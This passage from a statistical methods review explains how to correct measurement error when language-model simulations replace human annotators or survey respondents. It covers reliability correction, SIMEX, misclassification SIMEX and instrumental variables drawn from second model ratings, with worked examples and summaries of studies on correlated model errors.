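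Six models also disagreed about which business was more likely to succeed. Five of them chose the first business 75–100% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time. The average agreement between models, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.026 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But κ is designed for ratings of different items, as Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge, and here every choice was about the same pair. Two models that each pick the first business at random 85% of the time would have a κ of about 0 despite leaning the same way. Correcting a correlation with 0.026 as the reliability would multiply it by about six, which makes no sense. A usable reliability estimate would have to come from many texts and many simulated annotators.

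Their protocol groups the sources of variation under five headings:

- how the researcher defines the quality being rated
- the wording and layout of the prompt
- the models' own preferences
- how software extracts the answer
- how the researcher combines answers across runs, prompts and models

For a single label, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five paraphrases of the question, 20 runs of each, and two unrelated model families, which gives at least 120 judgments per item. The researcher combines these across runs, then paraphrases, then models. This should remove much more error than 120 runs of one prompt would. But they consider the shifts they found too large and systematic to treat as random noise, and they describe the protocol as a complement to checking labels against human data, not a replacement for it.

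### Dividing by people's own consistency

Researchers who build digital twins often adjust differently. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divide the twin's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own answers. The best-known result comes from an early version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, in which simulations based on interviews predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. For Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues report 71.7% accuracy for the twins and 81.7% for people repeating their answers, a ratio of 88%.

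These percentages are less impressive than they sound because random guessing scores well above zero. In Twin-2K-500, guessing was 59.2% accurate, which would give a ratio of 72%. In the revised version of the interview study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, simulations based on both interviews and surveys were 72.8% accurate on General Social Survey questions. People's own consistency was 79.5%, so the ratio is 92%. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would produce a ratio of 75%.

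People's consistency is also not an upper limit on how often a model can match them. Suppose people have a settled answer to a yes-or-no question but accidentally give the other one 10% of the time. If asked twice, they will give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always gave their settled answers would match what they said on a given occasion 90% of the time, so the ratio of the two rates would be about 110%.

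Even a better ratio wouldn't correct a link, because it averages over everyone and doesn't show whether the errors depend on the attribute. In the running example, a model that always gives each group's most common answer is right 60% of the time, and one that draws answers in the right proportions is right 52% of the time. But the first model widens the gap from 20 points to 100. If people repeat their choices 80% of the time, the first model's ratio is 75% and the second's is 65%. Dividing the first model's gap by its ratio would give an impossible 133 points.

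The interview study also uses Spearman's formula to measure agreement with individuals. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation between simulations and participants rises from 0.64 to 0.74 after adjusting for noise in both. Nearly all of the increase comes from adjusting for noise in participants' answers, because the model's answers were very stable between runs. Participants' answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.76, and dividing 0.64 by the square root of that alone gives 0.73. Zhang and Ma adjust their correlations for twins' personality traits for the same reason, to distinguish a poor simulation from an inconsistent person.

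### Noise in the human answers

Correcting for human inconsistency changes what the simulation is supposed to match. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train chatbots aren't stable preferences. They found 683 pairs in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of the pairs. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

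Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of these inconsistencies, each involving ratings of an identical prompt and response. They judged that 25 were non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference but had to give a rating, and that 14 were preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone might rate a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" differently if it seems balanced one day and evasive the next. Since the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

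The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. People with above-median inconsistency rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the pattern is real, the noise isn't classical, and Spearman's formula would not fully correct for it.

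Demographics, ideology and personality explained little or none of the differences in people's consistency, which may be the most useful finding for attribute–preference links. If older and younger people are equally inconsistent, neither the noise nor the tendency to rate prompts as less harmful should change the gap between their average ratings. But Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't rule out small differences. In the interview study, the most and least consistent political groups differed by 5.2 percentage points in consistency.

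When people choose between two responses, random mistakes shrink the gap between groups. If people accidentally choose the wrong response 10% of the time, a 25-point gap in their settled preferences appears as a 20-point gap in their recorded choices. A simulation with a 25-point gap would then match the gap in settled preferences but exaggerate the one in recorded choices.

The recorded link is the right target for a developer who wants to predict what annotators will choose next time, or to replace them in an existing process. The link with settled preferences is better for finding out what different groups of people want from a chatbot, provided such preferences exist. With non-attitudes, they don't, so there is no link to restore. The human and simulated figures should both measure the same link, because correcting only one of them can create or hide a difference.

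Random error in people's answers is unlikely to explain the largest exaggerations of group differences in simulated surveys. To halve the measured gap between groups on a yes-or-no question, people would have to give an answer that doesn't match their settled view 25% of the time. They would then give the same answer when asked again only 62.5% of the time.

Consistency checks also fail to detect disagreements about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If the first reading is more common among older people, age will predict the ratings even when both groups want the same things from a chatbot. Each annotator's ratings may be perfectly repeatable, so a reliability adjustment would not change the link between age and ratings.

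### When the link is already too strong

Reliability is never more than 1, so dividing by it can only move a correlation further from zero. This helps if noise has weakened the link, but increases the error if the simulation has exaggerated or reversed it.

In the revised interview study, human participants' attitudes had an average absolute correlation of 0.26 with political ideology. The figure was 0.57 for simulations based on demographics and 0.38 for those based on interviews and surveys, even though the latter had a high accuracy ratio of 92%. Spearman's correction would raise the 0.57 to 0.58 if the simulations' reliability were 0.95, or to 0.68 if it were 0.70, which might come from comparing prompts or models. Correcting the human figure instead, using the retest correlation of 0.76, raises it to about 0.30, or 0.34 if people's answers about their ideology are equally noisy. So human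 noise accounts for some of the difference between 0.26 and 0.57, but not most of it.

Davey Smith and Phillips describe a similar problem with trans fats. Reported intake had a correlation of only 0.34 with measurements from body fat, so a correction for reliability would be large. But health-conscious people may under-report the trans fats they eat, and they are also less likely to develop heart disease. The reporting errors could therefore create a link between reported intake and heart disease, which the correction would magnify. In one study, the correction implied that the true association was infinitely strong.

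Simulated judgments can give equally absurd results. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the persona explained about 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers, a correlation of 0.83. Those answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the answers of the real individuals. If the model's errors were classical and the human answers free of noise, dividing 0.83 by 0.28 would give the true correlation, but the result is about 3, and a correlation can't exceed 1. Spearman's explanation, sampling error, can't account for this with 14,000 respondents. The formula doesn't apply because the model's errors are related to the attributes.

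The correction can also distort a link that the simulation got right. Suppose a model receives only the annotator's age and draws its answers in the same proportions as humans of that age, so it reproduces the human gap of 20 points and correlation of 0.20. If a developer runs each persona twice, the two sets of answers have a correlation of only 0.04, because the runs have only age in common. The correction divides the original correlation of 0.20 by the square root of 0.04, which is also 0.20, and gives a corrected correlation of 1.

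The formula treats all variation between runs as error, but here the randomness represents real disagreement among people of the same age. Averaging has the same effect, raising the correlation with age to 0.54 with 10 draws per persona and 0.90 with 100, while the gap stays at 20 points.

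## Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX)

Dividing by the reliability corrects a correlation or the slope of a simple regression, but many analyses include several attributes at once or predict a yes-or-no choice. Cook and Stefanski published a more general method in 1994, called simulation-extrapolation or SIMEX. The analyst deliberately adds more random error to the data, measures how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to what the estimate would be with no error.

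### Adding error in steps

Take again the developer who uses simulated ratings to predict hours of chatbot use. The true slope is 1, the true ratings have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.5, so the estimated slope is 0.67. The procedure, which Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, also set out, goes as follows:

1. Add random noise to every simulated rating. The variance of the noise is λ times the original error variance, starting with λ = 0.5. (In this section λ is the amount of added error, not the shrinkage factor it stood for earlier.)
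2. Run the regression again and record the slope. Repeat this with fresh noise, perhaps 100 times, and average the slopes.
3. Do the same for λ = 1, 1.5 and 2.
4. Fit a curve to the average slopes, including the original slope at λ = 0, and read its value at λ = −1.

The total error variance is 0.5 × (1 + λ), which is zero when λ is −1. The analyst can't add a negative amount of noise, so they have to extrapolate to λ = −1.

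| λ | Total error variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0 (the original data) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| −1 (no error) | 0 | 1, which the curve should recover |

The corrected estimate depends on the curve used to extrapolate. A straight line through the five estimates gives 0.78 at λ = −1, and a quadratic gives 0.90. The exact relationship, the rational function 2/(3 + λ), gives 1. The quadratic falls short because it bends by the same amount everywhere, while the true curve bends more sharply as λ approaches −1. Stefanski and Cook expect this undercorrection in many regressions, but they don't consider it entirely bad, since a smaller correction also magnifies random error less. Fitting the quadratic to only λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 raises its result to 0.93 but makes the estimate less stable.

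The analyst must also know the error variance beforehand, because SIMEX does not estimate it. If the developer assumes a variance of 0.25 rather than 0.5, even the rational curve gives a slope of only 0.80. Assuming a variance of 1 gives a slope of 2.

In this simple case, dividing 0.67 by the reliability is quicker and gives exactly 1. SIMEX is more useful when the regression also includes age. In the earlier example, noise in the ratings made being older appear to add 0.14 hours of use a week, although age had no effect of its own. Adding more noise increases this false effect to 0.20 hours at λ = 1 and 0.24 at λ = 2. Extrapolating back with a quadratic reduces it to 0.04, and the correct curve reduces it to zero. The same simulations also correct the slope for the ratings.

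Hardin, Schmiediche and Carroll show a similar correction on 500 invented observations in *The Simulation Extrapolation Method for Fitting Generalized Linear Models*. Two of the four predictors contain error and have true coefficients of 3 and 4. Ignoring the error gives estimates of 2.85 and 3.90, while SIMEX gives 3.04 and 4.16. A correction that works on average can still make a particular estimate worse. Here, SIMEX moves the coefficient of one accurately measured predictor slightly further from its true value of 1, from 0.97 to 0.93.

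Corrected estimates usually have larger standard errors. An analyst can calculate these with the bootstrap, by drawing many new samples from the data and repeating the whole procedure on each. This took about 27 minutes for 3,145 people in one of Hardin and colleagues' examples. Quicker formulas exist for common regressions. If the error variance is itself an estimate, the standard error will be too small unless the analyst re-estimates that variance in every bootstrap sample.

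### Flipping choices instead of adding noise

In 2006, Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre published misclassification SIMEX (MC-SIMEX), a version for categories. It changes some of the recorded answers at random, because an analyst can't add a little noise to a choice between two responses.

It starts from an error matrix, a table of how often each true answer leads to each recorded one. This is the matrix for a model that flips 15% of choices in each direction:

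| | Recorded as preferring response A | Recorded as preferring the other |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers response A | 85% | 15% |
| Prefers the other response | 15% | 85% |

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the result of two rounds of flips. If each round flips 15% of choices, two rounds leave 25.5% wrong rather than 30%, because some of the later flips undo earlier ones. Setting λ to 1 adds one round to the errors already in the data. Setting it to 0.5 adds half a round, which means flipping 8.2% of choices, since doing that twice has the same effect as flipping 15% once.

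Each full round multiplies the gap between older and younger annotators by 0.7 (1 − α₀ − α₁). The gap is therefore

20 × 0.7^(1 + λ) points

The gap is 14 points in the original data, then falls to 11.7, 9.8, 8.2 and 6.9 as λ rises to 2. An exponential curve has exactly this shape and, extrapolated to λ = −1, recovers the human gap of 20 points, while a quadratic gives 19.4.

Dividing 14 by 0.7 also gives 20. This requires the same error rates as MC-SIMEX but no simulation or choice of curve, so it is faster for a simple gap between two groups.

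The two methods differ more when errors are common. If the model flips 35% of choices each way, the gap falls from 20 points to 6. Dividing by 0.3 restores it to 20 but more than triples the standard error. A quadratic curve raises it only to about 13 and roughly doubles the standard error. With several categories, the equivalent of division is inverting the error matrix. Zhao and Wang (2025) warn in *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* that this can be unstable and give impossible results, such as a share above 100%.

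MC-SIMEX is also easier to apply to complicated regressions. *SIMEX- And MCSIMEX-Algorithm for Measurement Error Models* (Lederer and Seibold, 2019) provides software that works with ordered ratings, multilevel models and survival analysis, among others. But MC-SIMEX needs a matrix for which fractional rounds exist, which rules out a yes-or-no judge whose two error rates add up to more than 1. For some other unsuitable matrices, the software can substitute the nearest one that works.

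### Interview answers rated by a language model

Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, studied which qualities of an interviewee's answer predict whether it contributes to a study's findings. They collected 16,940 answers from 343 interviews and had GPT-5.4 rate seven qualities of each answer on a three-point scale. Their regression also included three automatic measures, such as length. Clarity had almost no association with an answer's contribution, so they used SIMEX to check whether errors in the model's ratings had hidden a real association.

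The amount of noise was based on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was calculated from 100 answers that people had also rated. The table gives some of the regression coefficients before and after the correction.

| Quality of the answer | Original coefficient | After SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the study's research questions | 0.922 | 1.320 |
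| Personal meaning | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Specificity | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Spontaneity | 0.093 | 0.002 |
| Relevance to the interviewer's question | 0.081 | 0.040 |
| Clarity | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The main conclusions are the same in both sets of results, which Ivey and colleagues call consistent. Relevance to the research questions remains by far the strongest predictor, and clarity still isn't significant. But the correction raised the coefficient for relevance by 43% and almost eliminated the one for spontaneity. These changes probably have the same cause as the false age effect. When relevance is measured with error, part of its effect appears in the coefficients of related qualities, and the correction moves it back to relevance.

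The researchers balanced the 100 answers so that every rating was equally common, which probably made them more varied than the full set and so raised alpha. The ratings of the other answers may therefore be noisier than alpha suggests.

GPT-5.4 also produced the outcome, by rating how likely each answer was to have contributed to the published results. Among the largest disagreements reviewed, the model often rated short replies such as "No. Not really." lower than people did on most qualities. If the model underrates short replies on both relevance and contribution, the shared error creates a false link between the two. SIMEX adds independent noise to the predictors, so it can't detect the shared error and would tend to enlarge the false link.

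### Profile photos labelled by an algorithm

In *Smiles in Profiles*, Athey, Karlan and colleagues (2026) studied Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. They used an algorithm to label features of the photos in about 420,000 fundraising campaigns, such as whether the borrower was smiling. They then estimated how each feature affected the money a campaign raised per day, holding other characteristics fixed.

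To find the algorithm's error rates, they had people label 2,300 of the photos. They put those rates into MC-SIMEX.

| Feature | Labelled present when absent | Labelled absent when present | Original effect ($ a day) | After MC-SIMEX ($ a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 25.9% | 29.4% | 12.3 | 34.8 |
| Sunglasses | 32.2% | 33.3% | −9.6 | −29.1 |
| Glasses | 1.8% | 30.6% | −8.6 | −6.9 |
| Young | 18.7% | 40.1% | −8.4 | −11.3 |
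| Male | 31.7% | 0.8% | −9.9 | −50.0 |

The effect of smiling nearly tripled. It fell steadily as the researchers added errors, from $12.3 to $3.8 at λ = 1, as it should with random mislabelling. But the error rates may be too low. The annotators could say they were unsure whether someone was smiling, and only 1,505 photos received a definite label. Leaving out the difficult photos probably makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is.

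The corrected effect of being male, −$50, is much less believable. As the researchers added errors, the estimate went from −$9.9 to −$4.9, then −$1.0, then +$0.4, and Athey and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating from such an unstable path. In the audit, about 56% of the people the algorithm labels male are men, compared with under 1% of those it labels female. Comparing the two labels should therefore show about 56% of the true difference, which implies a true effect of roughly −$18. This calculation ignores the study's control variables, which can make the shrinkage worse, but the large gap between −$18 and −$50 is a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

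For glasses, by contrast, adding errors strengthened the estimated effect, so the correction weakened it. The paper reports no confidence intervals for the corrected estimates, so it's hard to tell how meaningful any of these changes is.

Athey and colleagues also ran randomised experiments in which people chose between profiles with artificial faces that differed in one feature. On a common scale, the corrected estimate of smiling's effect was larger than both the original and experimental estimates. The participants weren't Kiva lenders, so the experiments can't show which estimate is right for the website.

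### Realistic errors and fewer simulations

Standard SIMEX adds normally distributed noise. The shape of the noise hardly matters for the slope of a straight line, because the error affects the slope only through its variance. For other estimates, the correction can be biased if the actual errors are lopsided or occasionally very large.

*Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (Spicker, Wallace and Yi, 2021) uses real errors instead of assuming that errors follow a bell curve. If people have rated some of the same cases, the analyst subtracts their ratings from the simulated ones, then adds randomly chosen differences to each simulated rating, one for λ = 1, two for λ = 2 and so on. Without human ratings, the analyst can use half the difference between two repeated measurements, provided that errors in either direction are equally likely.

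Even when SIMEX uses a model's actual errors, it assumes that they are unrelated to the true ratings and to everything else in the analysis. If a model rates responses too high for older annotators and too low for younger ones, drawing errors at random from the whole set gives both groups the same mixture and loses the pattern that distorted the gap between their ratings. Measuring error by the differences between repeated runs also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

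Zhao and Wang's method, SIMFEX, keeps the extrapolation but replaces the random flips with a calculation. In the running example, the formula 20 × 0.7^(1 + λ) can replace the flips because it gives the gap at every step without changing any recorded choices.

Researchers tested SIMFEX on 4,778 people in the UK Biobank health study who had twice reported what they ate. They divided people into fifths by fat intake and estimated that one day's report puts about 37% of those in the top and bottom fifths into the wrong group, and over 70% of those in the middle three. The difference in body mass index between the highest and lowest fifths was 0.38 before correction, 0.54 with SIMFEX and 0.61 with MC-SIMEX. The standard error rose from 0.19 to about 0.27 with either method.

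Zhao and Wang also ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. In one logistic regression, MC-SIMEX cut the average bias from −0.36 to −0.04, but the typical size of the error in a single estimate (the root mean squared error) rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, because the corrected estimates varied more. In the linear regressions, both methods reduced both the bias and the typical error.

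### Simulated preferences

The interview and photo studies corrected errors in predictors, whereas simulated preferences are usually the outcome. Neither they nor the comparisons of human and simulated answers discussed earlier applied SIMEX to simulated preferences by annotator attribute. The arithmetic still gives a good idea of what would happen if SIMEX were applied this way.

Applied to ratings, SIMEX would not change the estimated gap between groups. Adding random noise to an outcome doesn't change either group's average, so the gap is the same at every λ. This is correct for classical error but wrong for mean-reverting error. If a model has shrunk a 20-point gap to 12, SIMEX still returns 12, however much noise the developer adds.

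When the judgments are choices between two responses, MC-SIMEX works if the model flips choices at random, at a known rate that is the same for both age groups. But a judge that relies on stereotypes can exaggerate the difference between the groups. Suppose it picks response A for 80% of older annotators and 20% of younger ones, when the human figures are 60% and 40%. The simulated gap is 60 points. If a developer assumes that the judge flips 15% of choices at random, adding more flips at that rate shrinks the gap to 42 points at λ = 1 and 29 at λ = 2. Extrapolating back with the exponential curve then gives 86 points, more than four times the human gap of 20.

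The procedure would give the developer no sign of the problem. The simulated gaps follow exactly the smooth curve expected, because the developer's own flips produced it. Flips at the same rate in both groups always shrink a gap, so extrapolating backwards always widens it, whatever caused the original distortion.

Measuring the error rate instead of assuming it can make the correction worse. If the judge knows only each annotator's age and draws its answers in the 80/20 proportions, 44% of its choices will differ from the real annotators' choices. Treating these differences as random flips means dividing the 60-point gap by 0.12, which gives an impossible gap of 500 points.

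A developer can relax the assumption of equal error rates by giving each group its own error matrix. Lederer and Seibold's software accepts separate matrices, and an example in its manual applies one to a mismeasured outcome. In the earlier case, the model flipped 5% of one kind of choice and 15% of the other, with the rates swapped between age groups, and the simulated gap was 26 points. Pooling the groups gives an error rate of 9% each way, and correcting for that widens the gap to 32 points, further from the true gap of 20. With separate matrices, adding errors widens the gap to about 31 points at λ = 1, so extrapolating back to zero error narrows it, and the correct curve reaches 20.

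Separate matrices require human choices from each age group, matched to the simulated ones, and a developer with that data can correct the gap more directly. They also don't help with the 80/20 judge, whose answers depend only on age. Another round of the same errors produces 80% and 20% again, so the gap stays at 60 points at every step and MC-SIMEX returns the uncorrected 60. Direct division would fail visibly, because the two error rates in each group add up to 1 and the developer would have to divide by zero.

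## Instrumental variables from repeated or independent measurements

SIMEX works only if the analyst already knows how large the errors are. Instrumental variables instead require a second noisy measurement of the same thing. Both measurements can be inaccurate, as long as their errors are unrelated. Language models often fail this condition because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### A second rating as an instrument

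The developer in the earlier example uses simulated ratings to predict hours of chatbot use. The true slope is 1, but noise reduces the estimate to 0.67. Suppose a second model also rates the responses on behalf of the same people. The two ratings are Ŷ₁ and Ŷ₂, and their errors, e₁ and e₂, each have a variance of 0.5.

Regressing hours on Ŷ₂ gives a slope of 0.67. Regressing Ŷ₁ on Ŷ₂ also gives 0.67, because the noise in Ŷ₂ weakens both slopes by the same proportion. Dividing the first slope by the second therefore gives the true value, 1. The variance of Ŷ₂ cancels, which leaves a ratio of covariances:

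estimated slope = Cov(Ŷ₂, hours) / Cov(Ŷ₂, Ŷ₁)

If the errors are unrelated to each other, to the true ratings and to anything else that affects hours, the top of the fraction is β × Var(Y) and the bottom is Var(Y). Statistical software usually gets the same answer in two stages, first predicting Ŷ₁ from the instrument, Ŷ₂, and then using the predicted values in the main regression.

With two equally noisy ratings, this amounts to dividing by the reliability. But an instrument also works when one rating is noisier than the other, and it extends easily to regressions with several predictors. The correction makes the estimate less precise, raising the standard error by at least half in this example.

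The instrument can be a much worse measurement than the rating it corrects. If Ŷ₂ shrinks every difference between people, the shrinkage appears in both covariances and cancels. Shrinkage in Ŷ₁ remains, so if Ŷ₁ reduces real differences to 60% of their size, the method gives a slope of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The same problem occurs with choices. If each model flips 15% of them at random in each direction, the corrected slope is 1/0.7, or 1.43. Zhang and Ma found that the errors of digital twins are mean-reverting, so overcorrection is a risk when using them.

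### Three experiments repeated at Caltech

Either rating can serve as the instrument for the other, and in a real sample the two choices give somewhat different estimates. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2015) combines them with a method called obviously related instrumental variables (ORIV). The analyst stacks two copies of the data. The first copy uses Ŷ₁ as the predictor and Ŷ₂ as the instrument, and the second swaps them. A single regression on the stacked data gives roughly the average of the two estimates. Each person now appears twice, so the standard errors will be too small unless the analyst clusters them by person.

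For a correlation, noise in the outcome matters too, so the method needs two measurements of both variables:

corrected correlation = corrected slope × √(covariance of the two predictor measurements / covariance of the two outcome measurements)

Each covariance estimates the true variance of its variable, because independent errors don't contribute to it.

The data came from paid surveys that over 90% of Caltech's undergraduates completed in 2014 and 2015. Two measurements of the same attitude to risk typically correlated at about 0.6, so noise made up roughly 40% of the variance. The researchers then repeated three well-known experiments.

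The first was about competition. Niederle and Vesterlund had concluded that women avoid competing partly for reasons other than caution and lower confidence. At Caltech, 40% of men and 21% of women chose to be paid by tournament, a gap of 19 percentage points. Accounting for performance and expected rank reduced the gap to 11 points. Adding one measure of risk attitudes and one of overconfidence made no difference, but a different pair cut it to 5 points. With all 18 measures, the gap was also 5 points and no longer statistically significant.

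This result came from adding controls rather than from ORIV, but the underlying problem is the same, because a noisy control removes only part of the influence of the variable it measures. In a simulation by Gillen and colleagues, a control with 30% noise produced an estimated effect of 0.16 when the true effect was zero. But the remaining gap in the Caltech result may not be zero, since the standard error is 3.4 points and a gap of 10 points is still compatible with the data.

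The second experiment compared ways of measuring attitudes to risk. The correction raised the correlation between an investment task and a choice among six lotteries from 0.47 to 0.71, so noise had been hiding a strong link. The correlation between people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks and the sums they would accept instead of a gamble rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, so those two measures seem to capture different things.

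In the third, the researchers compared people's dislike of gambles with unknown odds with their dislike of gambles whose odds are known but take two steps to work out. The correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.02), so two traits that had looked distinct may be nearly the same.

Gillen and colleagues advise treating a corrected correlation above 1 as strong evidence that the true correlation is 1. That would be dangerous with simulated judgments, because errors related to the attributes can also push a corrected correlation above 1, as they did with Gemini's survey answers.

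### When the second measurement comes from another language model

ORIV looks well suited to language models, because a second model can rate everything again for very little money. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how much generative AI could help with each of 18,796 work tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 rated about a fifth of them again. In a regression of wages on each occupation's average score, the coefficient was 0.080 with Haiku's scores alone and 0.100 with Sonnet's scores as the instrument.

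The 25% increase is the right correction only if the two Claude models make unrelated errors. On 114 tasks that GPT-4o mini also rated, Haiku's and Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.77, while GPT-4o mini's correlated at only 0.41 with Haiku's and 0.31 with Sonnet's. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. But the two Claude models may agree partly because they share mistakes, which would bias the estimate. If GPT-4o mini is simply noisier, using it as the instrument would only make the estimate less precise.

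The paper estimates only one coefficient, on an interaction term, with both ORIV and a conventional instrument. The estimate was 0.048 before correction, 0.041 with ORIV and 0.234 with the conventional instrument. The conventional instrument may also correct other problems, but the two corrected estimates are too far apart to support the abstract's claim that the methods give consistent results.

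Related errors leave an extra term in the bottom of the fraction, since Cov(Ŷ₂, Ŷ₁) now includes the covariance of the errors:

estimated slope = β × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Cov(e₁, e₂))

If the errors are identical, Cov(e₁, e₂) equals Var(e) and the correction achieves nothing. A larger sample doesn't reduce this bias.

### How closely models' errors are related

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on harder questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. In another test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 jobs. Their errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different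 companies.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to have more correlated errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. Choosing newer and better models as instruments for one another may therefore increase the correlation between their errors.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an even higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation stayed about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

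Both correlations overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap. Spiro calculated each error as the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always gave the right probability would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be off by the same amount on each event. In the résumé task, any noise in the human rating similarly enters both models' errors.

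Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using claims that are definitely true or false. They tested 15 open-weight models and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. The average correlation between errors in the models' written answers was 0.25. When the researchers instead read each model's verdict from its internal activity, using one of two simple classifiers, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families.

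The table applies these correlations to the developer's example. The correlations come from quite different tasks, so the corrected slopes are illustrations, not forecasts for simulated ratings.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Source of the figure | Corrected slope (true value 1, uncorrected 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | independent errors | 1.00 |
| 0.26 | true-or-false claims, different families | 0.88 |
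| 0.36 | true-or-false claims, same family | 0.85 |
| 0.65 | résumé ratings | 0.75 |
| 0.77 | forecasts | 0.72 |
| 1 | identical errors | 0.67 |

At 0.77, the instrument restores only about a sixth of what the slope lost to noise. At 0.26, it restores about two-thirds, which is a worthwhile improvement but still leaves the estimate too low.

Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without human labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers.

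A developer could do something similar by asking two models whether a persona prefers response A, and then whether it prefers the other response. This check would reveal contradictions that both models share, but it would miss their shared stereotypes. If both models exaggerate how much older people like response A, their answers to the two questions can still be consistent.

### Using human labels to choose or repair instruments

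Shared errors are easier to handle when people have labelled some of the cases, because the analyst can then see the errors directly. ForestIV, from *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (Yang, McFowland and colleagues, 2020), takes its instruments from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. ForestIV uses one tree's predictions as the noisy predictor and other trees' predictions as the instruments.

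The method first removes any tree whose predictions are related to the chosen tree's errors in the labelled data. It then keeps the remaining trees that best predict the chosen tree's output. It repeats this with each tree as the predictor and rejects any final estimate that differs significantly from the one based on the labelled data alone.

The method can work with yes-or-no predictions, even when their errors are correlated. An instrument has to be unrelated to the errors in the prediction it is used to correct. In a test on a bank's records of which customers opened a savings account, one tree's predictions were almost unrelated to another's errors, although the two trees' errors had an average correlation of 0.47. Errors in a yes-or-no prediction are also negatively related to the truth, and this relationship (average covariance −0.079) nearly cancelled the one between the trees' errors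 (0.071). Yang and colleagues show that the two relationships usually have opposite signs, but they may not always be so similar in size.

EnsembleIV, a later method by the same four researchers, repairs unsuitable instruments instead of discarding them. Burtch, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *EnsembleIV*, subtract just enough of the first prediction from the second to remove the second's relationship with the first one's errors:

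repaired instrument = Ŷ₂ − k × Ŷ₁, where k = Cov(Ŷ₂, e₁) / Cov(Ŷ₁, e₁)

The value of k comes from the labelled data. In the developer's example, an error correlation of 0.77 makes k equal to 0.77, and the repaired instrument recovers the true slope of 1. However, the subtraction also removes much of the instrument's useful signal, so the standard error is about 1.8 times what it would be with independent errors, even before allowing for uncertainty in k.

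Burtch and colleagues tested the method on the same bank data, with 4,500 labelled cases, 40,711 unlabelled ones and a simulated outcome whose true slope was 0.5. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions. The typical error, which combines bias and standard error, is calculated here from their figures.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest's predictions, uncorrected | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
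| Labelled cases only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| EnsembleIV, three strongest instruments | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| EnsembleIV, instruments condensed into three | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| EnsembleIV, instruments chosen by a lasso regression | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The correction is a large improvement on using the predictions as they are. Compared with analysing only the labelled cases, though, two versions are slightly better and one is worse. Gradient boosting, another way of combining trees, worked better and reduced the typical error to 0.06–0.07.

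Several language models could replace the trees, since the repair works for any group of predictors. But the repair requires human labels, and a developer who has those can also use them to correct the simulated judgments directly.

### Instruments from similar documents

In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) create instruments without human labels or a second model. They randomly split a collection of documents in half and match each document in the first half with the most similar one in the second. The same model rates both, and the matched document's rating is the instrument. Poor matches weaken the instrument but don't necessarily bias the estimate.

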